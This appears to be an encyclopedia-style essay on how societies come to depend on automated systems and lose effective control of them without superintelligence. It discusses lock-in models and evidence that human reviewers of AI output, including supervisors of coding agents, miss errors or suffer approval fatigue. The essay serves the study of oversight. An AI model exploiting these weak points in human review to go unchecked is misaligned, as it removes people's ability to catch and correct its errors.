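# Human dependence on automated infrastructure and decision-making short of superintelligence

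## The concern and its history

A society depends on automated infrastructure when it relies on machines to run its vital services or make its important decisions, and has kept no workable way to do these things itself. Worry about such dependence is older than artificial intelligence (AI) and more modest than the best-known fear about AI, that a machine far more intelligent than people will escape their control. Ordinary software, if widely installed and hard to replace, might be enough to leave people formally in charge of systems they cannot stop without serious harm. Researchers disagree about how far this dependence could go and whether it could become permanent.

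To help distinguish the terms, suppose a town's waterworks once employed operators who set the pumps, opened the valves and dosed the chlorine by hand. The utility buys control software that does all this more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. Over fifteen years the operators retire, nobody hires successors, and the hand-operated valves rust shut. The managers still have the legal right and the physical means to switch the software off, but if they do, the town runs out of safe water within a day or two.

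Delegation means giving a machine a task or decision that a person used to carry out, as the town did when it gave the software control of the valves and the chlorine. The town has since come to depend on the software, which means that losing it would cause serious harm because no workable substitute is ready. A utility could delegate just as much but depend on the software far less if it kept a trained crew and drilled them every month.

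The managers' switch gives them formal control, the legal right or technical means to overrule or stop a system. They lack effective control, the practical ability to understand a system, overrule it in time and bear the cost of doing so. In the case as described the obstacle is cost, but it could also be that nobody on the staff can tell a wrong dose from a right one, or that somebody can, but only after the water has reached the taps. If the council decides it wants hand operation back, then learns that this would take four years and double everyone's bill, the town is in lock-in, a state that is costly to leave even when people would prefer another. None of this requires superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, because the waterworks software may be good only at running the waterworks.

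### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A software failure at the waterworks could cause a severe but recoverable disruption: people fall ill, the army brings in tankers of water, and engineers restore the supply two weeks later. A lasting dependence that people could still reverse may involve no failure at all. The water flows for decades, and the council could rebuild a manual crew if it were willing to pay. Permanent disempowerment differs from both because people have lost the ability to influence the decisions that shape their future and have no realistic way of regaining it.

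Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any route to recovery as four separate claims. Each needs its own support, and they warn that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole pathway. In their account, permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster and coexist with material prosperity. But delegation alone does not establish it, since people may keep their decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

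This matters for reading almost any evidence on the subject. A blackout that ends after two weeks shows that automated systems can fail badly but, if anything, also that people could recover. A hospital that would have to pay a ruinous sum to leave its software supplier shows that leaving is expensive, but it does not show that nobody could ever leave.

### From Butler to Asilomar

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, set out an early version of the worry in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Partly joking, he treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection, and imagines courtship between steam engines. He also observes that people and machines need each other. If every animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he wrote, the loss of human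 life would be fearful, and machines would fare as badly, or worse, without people to feed, mend and build them. He expected people to go on building machines until machines could reproduce, a possibility that John von Neumann later analysed mathematically.

Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he added, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest." Whether people could do without something is a first test of dependence, but failing it does not establish servitude. Victorian Britain could not have done without its horses either, though people controlled them.

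Butler did not describe how people would lose the ability to do without machines. E. M. Forster imagined this loss step by step in *The Machine Stops* (1909). In his story people live underground in single rooms, and one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds because hardly anyone goes. People thereby lose their fallback, a separate way to keep a service running when the automated system is off. Knowledge has also become so specialised that the better a man knows his own duties on the Machine, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole. Faults appear in the music, the fruit and the bathwater, and people complain and then get used to them. When the beds stop arriving, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus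 itself needs mending. Late in the collapse, people talk of asking the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works.

The Machine in Forster's "The Machine Stops" is neither clever nor hostile, and in theory it remains humanity's tool to the end. The story therefore depicts dependence better than most fiction about rebellious robots. It isn't evidence of what would happen, though, since Forster chose the ending. Even in his version some people survive, the "Homeless" who live on the surface without the Machine.

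Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how people could lose control of their machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) answers critics who dismissed Butler on the ground that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, so it must always stay open to human correction. Wiener replied that a machine that does not exceed human intelligence in any way may still work much faster than people do, and they may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to be useful. He wrote that human slowness alone may nullify "our effective control of our machines," as when a driver sees a wall but cannot brake before hitting it.

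Wiener added that the owner of an off switch needs to know when to press it. Without that information, he is like a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This example is more useful than the car because it doesn't depend on electronic speed, only on bottles piling up faster than the news reaches the owner.

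Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shifted attention to the institution around the machine. He argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Carr, *Eliza's World*, 2008). He admitted that this was nearly a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that introducing a computer into a complex activity may be an irreversible commitment. Society after the Second World War did not need computers to survive, but came to need them because government, business and industry embraced them and reorganized in ways that only computers could sustain.

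Kevin Kelly, then editor-at-large of the magazine *Wired*, answered Carr by copying out Weizenbaum's passage with "printing" in place of "computer," and it reads just as well. Kelly wrote that printing and writing also became pervasive, indispensable and irreversible, and that people were better off for it, so these properties are not by themselves reasons to worry. He is right, and his reply defeats any argument that we have lost control of something simply because we cannot do without it. But the comparison is weaker for systems that make decisions. A society that cannot do without books still has readers who judge what the books contain, and it has many presses, which do not all fail at once. For software that doses a water supply, someone would have to check case by case that people can still judge its decisions and that the systems would not all fail together.

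Weizenbaum had a second objection, which applies even when the systems work. In the preface and introduction to his book, reprinted in the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. His evidence was the reception of ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist largely by rephrasing a patient's statements as questions. Some psychiatrists nonetheless proposed developing it into a treatment, with one computer system handling several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum concluded that public decisions about a new technology depend much more on what people believe it can do than on what it can actually do.

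Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," whose bombs killed three people, gave the idea of drifting into dependence its fullest statement. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reproduces the passage, which Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book doesn't name Kaczynski as the author until the next page. One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he still saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

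Kaczynski starts by supposing that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, without knowingly handing over power or having the machines seize it. As society grows more complex, people eventually become unable to make the decisions that keep it running intelligently. At that stage the machines are "in effective control," and people cannot turn them off because doing so "would amount to suicide." If people do keep control of the large systems, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to hold it and everyone else to be superfluous. He added a motive to Weizenbaum's account by explaining how a series of reasonable choices to delegate could lead to an outcome nobody chose.

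In 2008 and 2009, a panel of AI researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) examined such fears. It met at Asilomar, California, a site chosen partly because it had hosted the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion," in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were.

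The same interim report discusses dependence separately, under shorter-term and legal questions. There the panellists asked for research on smooth transitions between automated reasoning and human control, and on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainties. They also discussed who would be liable for a damaging and unforeseen error by an autonomous system, such as one that might decide on medical therapy or the targeting of weapons. Horvitz and Selman also noted a "natural increase of reliance on automation." The panel thus treated loss of control as distant speculation about very intelligent machines, and handovers between people and machines as practical engineering. It did not treat a failed handover as a way of losing control. The panel was calm about loss of control, but Selman wrote in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that five years later a good fraction of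 AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception was starting to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the origin of that study to the panel.

### Why the argument does not need superintelligence

Kaczynski is the only one of these writers who starts by assuming machines that outdo people at everything, and most steps in his argument don't depend on that assumption. People delegate a task when a machine does it better, or when they believe it does, as ELIZA's admirers did. The waterworks software has to be better than the operators only at running a waterworks, not at chess or persuasion.

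The danger also depends on how widely people use a system and how hard it is to replace. If one town loses its software, its neighbours can lend operators and tankers. If every utility in the country has bought the same product and dismissed its crews, none has operators to lend. The software is no more intelligent in the second case. Sienicki and Sienicki write that more limited systems can create difficult control problems once they are deployed at sufficient scale or connected to consequential decisions.

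In Kaczynski's passage, however, the machines' superiority also explains why people can never take the decisions back, because the work has become too hard for human minds. People ran waterworks before and could learn to do it again, so the harm would occur while they were learning. An argument that doesn't assume superintelligence can therefore show fairly easily that dependence is harmful, but it needs a further reason to believe that the dependence is permanent. Several recent authors have tried to supply one.

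### Control as something institutions have or lack

Most writing on AI and loss of control is about whether people can constrain a particular machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is instead about whether people can still get what they want. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and winning a lottery once isn't control, because the winner can't do it reliably. A person, a company, a government or a loose community of researchers can set the goals.

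Chin and colleagues name four things that such a body needs, which the waterworks can illustrate. It must be able to set its goals and later change them, for instance by adopting a stricter standard for lead. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which here means accurate gauges, a person or system that decides how to respond to the readings, and valves that move. Its responses must be varied and strong enough to match whatever disturbs the supply, a requirement the paper takes from cybernetics and calls requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts must fit together, and they conflict if the software vendor earns more by cutting chlorine costs than by keeping the water safe.

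An institution can lose any of these without a machine gaining anything. When a utility dismisses its last operators, it shrinks its own range of responses, but no AI acquires a goal or a plan as a result. Chin and colleagues therefore conclude that people can lose control, in varying degrees, through AI far below superintelligence. The definition also separates being able to stop a system from being able to manage without it, a distinction that the idea of an off switch tends to obscure. The managers of the waterworks can stop the software at any moment, so they control it in the narrow sense, but they can't keep the town supplied without it, and the supply is what they care about.

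The definition is very broad. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, and what counts as "plausible" or "reliable" in their definition depends on context. An institution can therefore have lost control under any of the three outcomes, including one that hiring more staff would fix. They also insist that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, which is more useful for sorting cases. A shift manager may have lost all say over the pumps while the utility's board still gets the water quality it asks for. If the board can no longer change supplier, the vendor may have a good deal of control and the townspeople rather little.

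## Why organisations hand decisions to machines

Organisations delegate decisions to machines because a machine decides more cheaply, sooner, or better on average, and some do it because a competitor already has. They can become dependent without intending to. At the waterworks, for example, the managers only had to prefer a product that cost less and made fewer mistakes for the town to come to depend on software.

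### Cost, speed, accuracy and rivals

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) compares the cost to a firm of using a person or an AI system for a single task. It adds a charge for risk to the direct cost of each. For a person this covers errors, absence and the chance of leaving, and for a machine it covers unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. Under the paper's "substitution principle", moving work to the machine saves money exactly when the machine is cheaper after this adjustment. The principle is close to a truism, and the list of costs is the more interesting part of the paper.

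Suppose an insurer pays its staff $20 to settle a claim and loses another $1 per claim to their mistakes. Software would cost $1 million to develop and $2 per claim to run, and its mistakes would cost $5 per claim. Over 50,000 claims, development adds $20 to each, so the software costs $27 per claim against $21 for staff, and the insurer keeps its staff on the work. Over 100,000 claims, the software costs only $17 per claim, and the insurer switches entirely. The switch is abrupt because splitting the claims between staff and software has no advantage in this model, so the cheaper option gets the whole task unless the costs are equal or a rule limits the choice. If courts then made the insurer pay $10 per claim for the software's mistakes instead of $5, the software would cost $22 per claim and the insurer would return the work to its staff.

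Speed matters most when somebody is waiting. A lender that answers in a minute will take borrowers from one that needs three days, even at the same interest rate. Speed also makes human checking look slow. If a clerk needs an hour to write a report and a colleague needs ten minutes to check it, the check takes up a seventh of the total time. When software writes the report in one minute, the same check takes up ten of the eleven minutes and becomes the obvious step to cut.

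The most respectable reason to delegate decisions to machines is that they produce better results on average, and this is often a sound reason. Banerjee and colleagues cite an experiment in which generative AI improved both the speed and the quality of professional writing, though other studies they review found that the benefits vary across workers and tasks. A hospital that refused a more accurate system out of attachment to its old methods would be harming patients. But managers calculate the average from cases they have already seen. A system that outperforms staff on ordinary cases may do worse on rare ones, and managers will have seen few of those when they decide whether to adopt it.

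Once a competitor has automated, the insurer can no longer weigh software only against its own present costs. If the competitor settles claims for $17 and cuts its premiums, the insurer will lose customers by staying manual. Firms also adopt the same practices because of professional norms or imitation, which have little to do with measured efficiency. Banerjee and colleagues mention these pressures but leave them, and rivalry between firms, out of their model.

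Each insurer in this story acts sensibly, but together they produce a result that nobody chose or was asked about. Once the last insurer has switched to automated decisions, no firm employs claims handlers, the courses that trained them have closed, and a customer who would gladly pay extra for a human decision cannot buy one.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The best-known account of how separate choices add up in this way is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989). In his model, newcomers choose one at a time between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. An automated system might gain value because its makers fix the faults that early users find, or because new recruits arrive already trained on it.

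Each organisation that automates can make automation more attractive to the next, even if a manual route would be better with equal numbers on each. Suppose an automated route has a benefit of 10 + 0.1n and a manual route has a benefit of 12 + 0.1m, where n and m are the numbers of organisations already using each. With 50 on each route, the manual one is worth 17 and the automated one 15. With 60 automated and 40 manual, both are worth 16. If one more organisation automates, the automated route becomes the better choice. Every newcomer then automates, so the numbers never become equal again.

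This example doesn't explain how automation got its lead, since organisations with these payoffs would all start out manual. An earlier version of the model, in Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), has two kinds of newcomer with opposite tastes, equally common and arriving in random order. Suppose the second kind gets 12 + 0.1n from automation and 10 + 0.1m from manual work. While neither route leads by more than 20, each kind follows its own taste, so the lead shifts by one at random with each newcomer. Eventually one route leads by more than 20, and from then on both kinds choose it. With these numbers, automation wins half the time, and it takes about 440 newcomers on average for either route to win. If the second kind's starting payoff from automation were 13 instead of 12, automation would win about 60% of the time.

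Even an observer who knows everybody's preferences can't predict which route will win. After the tipping point, small subsidies to the losing side don't change the outcome, because the gap keeps widening. In this model, a trade could just as well get locked into manual work as into using machines.

In a second version of Arthur's model, adopters reach a bad outcome without any bad luck. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the payoffs. Technique A yields 10 to the first adopter and 1 more for every ten adoptions, while technique B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Everyone has the same payoffs, and every newcomer picks A because B, with no adopters, still yields only 4. After 90 adoptions A yields 19, whereas B would have yielded 31 if people had adopted it instead.

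The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can often see such a trap coming and make money by avoiding it. The owner of B could sell below cost until enough customers had joined, then raise the price. They argued that if an inferior technique survives anyway, replacing it would probably cost more than it is worth. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so buyers and suppliers may expect A to stay ahead.

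The objection also favours automation, because the owners of automated systems can sell at a loss to build a lead. Hardly anybody owns the manual alternative, so only unions and staffing agencies have much to gain from subsidising it.

The strength of the effect for AI remains uncertain. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market if wider use eventually stops adding benefits. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out that an application built around the quirks of one AI model may be costly to move to another. But this ties a customer to a supplier, which is a narrower problem than being tied to automation.

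### What happens when checking declines

In Arthur's model, a technology gets better, or at least more useful, as more people adopt it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, also includes an advantage to doing what others do, but allows the quality of the work to fall. The payoff from delegating is U(n) = P(n)/C + rn, where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people delegating and r is the benefit from each additional user. Quality may improve at first, but past some level of adoption it declines because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results.

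Dividing quality by effort can favour worse work. A checked report of quality 10 that takes five hours scores 2, while an unchecked report of quality 8 that takes two hours scores 4. The benefit of joining the majority can then hide the decline in quality. If effort is fixed at 1 and each new user adds 0.1 to the payoff but lowers quality by 0.05, delegating becomes steadily more attractive as the work gets worse.

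Hila describes the choice of whether to check AI output as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two consultancies earn 3 each if both check their AI-written reports. If only one checks, it earns 0 and its faster rival earns 5. If neither checks, they earn 1 each. Skipping the check pays better whatever the other firm does, so both skip it and earn less than if both had checked. Hila thinks AI suppliers may make this worse, since they can attract users with answers that sound trustworthy instead of answers that are easy to verify.

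Hila doesn't treat the bad outcome as inevitable. A minority of careful users may hold out, and the arrangement may become unstable once nobody can tell good work from bad. One proposed remedy is open discussion among colleagues, which can lead to shared norms. The other is for institutions to change the payoffs with audits, disclosure rules and penalties. Audits seem more likely to work among competitors, who have little reason to keep a promise that a rival can break undetected. All of this is theory, and the pessimistic result depends on a fall in quality that Hila assumes but does not measure.

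### An irreversibility result and its assumptions

Banerjee and colleagues reach a conclusion that sounds stronger, under the heading "Irreversibility of Automation." Once an AI system is strictly cheaper than a given worker, after adjusting for risk, the cheapest arrangement never goes back to that worker. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Human costs stay fixed.
- The AI system's risk-adjusted costs never rise.
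- Switching costs are negligible.
- No regulation or other constraint limits the firm's choice.

The first two do nearly all the work. If one price stands still and the other never rises, their order cannot reverse.

The third assumption makes this an odd sort of irreversibility, because a firm in the model could go back to human staff at any time at no expense but has no reason to. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect automation to last, but not to think that people would be unable to undo it.

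Recent prices fit the assumption of falling costs. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), down from $10 for the previous version. But a supplier could raise its prices once its competitors were gone, and displaced workers might accept lower pay. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that irreversibility is "not absolute," and name new regulation, retraining and increased AI risk among the changes that could bring people back.

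They also work out that if a regulator demands a minimum share of human work and machines are cheaper, a firm uses only the minimum. Such a rule keeps people on the payroll but gives the firm no reason to make their contribution useful.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

AI systems became able to do far more paid work during 2026. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%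 by November 2026, and lists about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These scores measure ability, which firms may be slow to use or may never use. The index also leaves out work that involves dealing with other people and work whose quality takes time to show. Many of the decisions that matter most for dependence are of the second kind, since a bad loan or a badly set pump may look fine for months. A client who can't tell in advance which three projects in five will fall short has to check all of them.

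Delegation has probably gone furthest in software development. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes AI agents that plan, write, test and revise code over many steps, while people increasingly set the goals and quality requirements. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

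Ordinary businesses are further behind. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. This is weak evidence of how much firms delegate decisions, because a firm that uses AI to write advertising copy counts the same as one that lets software refuse loans. Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating exposure to AI, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as one process. They cite research in which firms that invested in AI increased both employment and sales.

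### The case for slow adoption under human direction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against expecting a rush to delegate. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, and argue that adoption can go no faster than people change their routines, organisations and laws. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories and reorganised the work. They expect adoption of AI to be slowest where errors are dangerous, because regulators and buyers there demand evidence of safety.

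They also expect people to stay in charge. They think more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them, much as factory workers came to tend machines. People can supervise systems by auditing them, monitoring them and restricting what they can do, without having to approve every output. In their view, competitive pressure to cut corners on safety differs from one industry to another, and regulators can deal with it industry by industry.

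This argument is about the delay between what AI can do and what organisations let it do, so the jump in the Remote Labor Index does not refute it. The Google DeepMind figure fits the argument rather well. The argument answers Hila less well, because human direction protects people only if those directing the AI still check its work, and Hila argues that competition may reward them for stopping.

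Some firms have automated customer service and then decided they still needed people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. A month later it withdrew the cuts and conceded that the jobs were not redundant.

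These cases suggest that competition can also push firms back towards employing people. Poor service harms a firm too, and managers respond when customers or staff complain loudly enough. They are less likely to correct errors nobody notices, such as a slightly wrong dose of chlorine. Both companies also changed their minds within about fifteen months, while people who knew the work were still easy to find, and Klarna kept its assistant running alongside the new recruits. A utility that advertised for pump operators fifteen years after its last ones retired might get no qualified applicants.

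## Why human review often fails to catch machine errors

Organisations that delegate a decision to a machine often keep a person to check for mistakes, which seems to preserve effective control with little human work. In the strictest arrangement, a human in the loop, a person must approve each of the machine's proposals before it takes effect. But people are rather bad at catching occasional mistakes by a machine that is usually right, and their employers often give them little time, information or reason to try.

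### Accepting wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it fails to flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a 1990s experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students using it knew that it could fail and that their gauges were fully reliable.

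Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted it. They thought the aid was about 81% reliable when it was really 94% reliable, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors well. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, against 84 for the students without the aid. An employer would have been right to install the aid, even though staff using it would have missed far more of the events it failed to announce.

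Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews obeyed wrong instructions and missed events the system hadn't announced as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to obey wrong instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

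In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents have also missed errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic or better Python skills supervised an agent that wrote short programs. Some programs contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and the participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have found few of the errors. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but people who often delegated work to AI did no better than people who rarely did.

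A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a program that had openly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier programs performed.

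Physicians also often miss errors in AI output. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care physicians to edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In another trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that taught them, among other things, to evaluate AI output critically. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice did not.

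An omission can be harder to find than a false statement. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a legal brief drafted by AI. A colleague can catch an invented case by looking up every case the brief cites. But if the brief leaves out the decisive precedent, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, and the colleague has to repeat the research to find it. That would cancel most of the saving that led the firm to delegate the work.

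Automation bias varies in strength across settings, and some well-known experiments probably exaggerate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, while all four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. In another 29, they corrected a wrong judgement after good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found some automation bias among both West Point cadets and the general public, though in fewer than a tenth of cases.

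### Why a good reviewer is usually wrong to object

Even a reviewer who resists automation bias can be wrong most of the times she objects if the system rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 10 are wrong. The reviewer catches 6 of the 10, which is better than the programmers managed, but she also rejects 2% of the 990 correct recommendations, or about 20. Of her 26 objections, 20 are mistaken, or 77%. She makes the right decision 976 times a day, while a colleague who approves everything unread does so 990 times.

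She prevents 6 errors and raises 20 false alarms, so she still does more good than harm if an uncaught error is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is easily true at the waterworks, where an error could poison people and a false alarm means a second chlorine test. But her manager sees the 20 delays and the complaints about them, not the 6 accidents she prevented, and may naturally ask her to object less.

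When the system is more accurate, her objections are less likely to be right. If only 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and she reviews as before, she catches about three errors every five days and still raises about 20 mistaken objections a day, or about 33 for each correct one. Her manager might reasonably conclude that her job is no longer needed, though the rare errors she catches may be as harmful as before.

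Effort and fatigue also discourage reviewers from objecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue," in which people who supervise AI agents receive so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, reviewing fewer requests need not mean less control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupted them more often. These users may be saving their attention for the moments that need it.

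### Whether the reviewer improves on the machine

The largest body of evidence on this comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse, by roughly 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

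The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People had the final say in more than 95% of the combinations studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is worse at the task is also worse at judging when to overrule the machine.

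This matters for human review because organisations tend to delegate the decisions that machines make better than people. If the pattern holds, giving a weaker reviewer the final say will lower the quality of those decisions on average. But the average can mislead when some errors are much more serious than others. A reviewer who spoils several trivial decisions but prevents one disaster would score badly in most of these experiments, yet would be worth keeping at a waterworks.

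It is uncertain how far the findings apply to the systems of late 2026. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most tested simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. An October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again trailed the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human audits.

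However, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They also did better with GPT-4o than on their own on questions it could not solve by itself, which suggests that they were not just copying its answers. In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this is a correlation.

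### Why review worked in Swedish breast screening

The most encouraging evidence comes from a trial in ordinary medical practice. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

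Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard pairs of radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading* (2026) reports that the AI group also had fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could have been due to chance. The radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

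Radiologists are also susceptible to bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A hospital would not accept a real product with an error rate anywhere near 30%, but the experiment makes it unlikely that the Swedish radiologists succeeded through vigilance alone.

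The organisation of the work probably mattered more. Radiologists in the trial examined the scans instead of checking reports written by the AI, and they had trained for this task and done it before the AI arrived. The AI sent about nine scans in ten to a single reader, which left more time for the riskiest tenth. People reviewing a finished decision usually have neither advantage.

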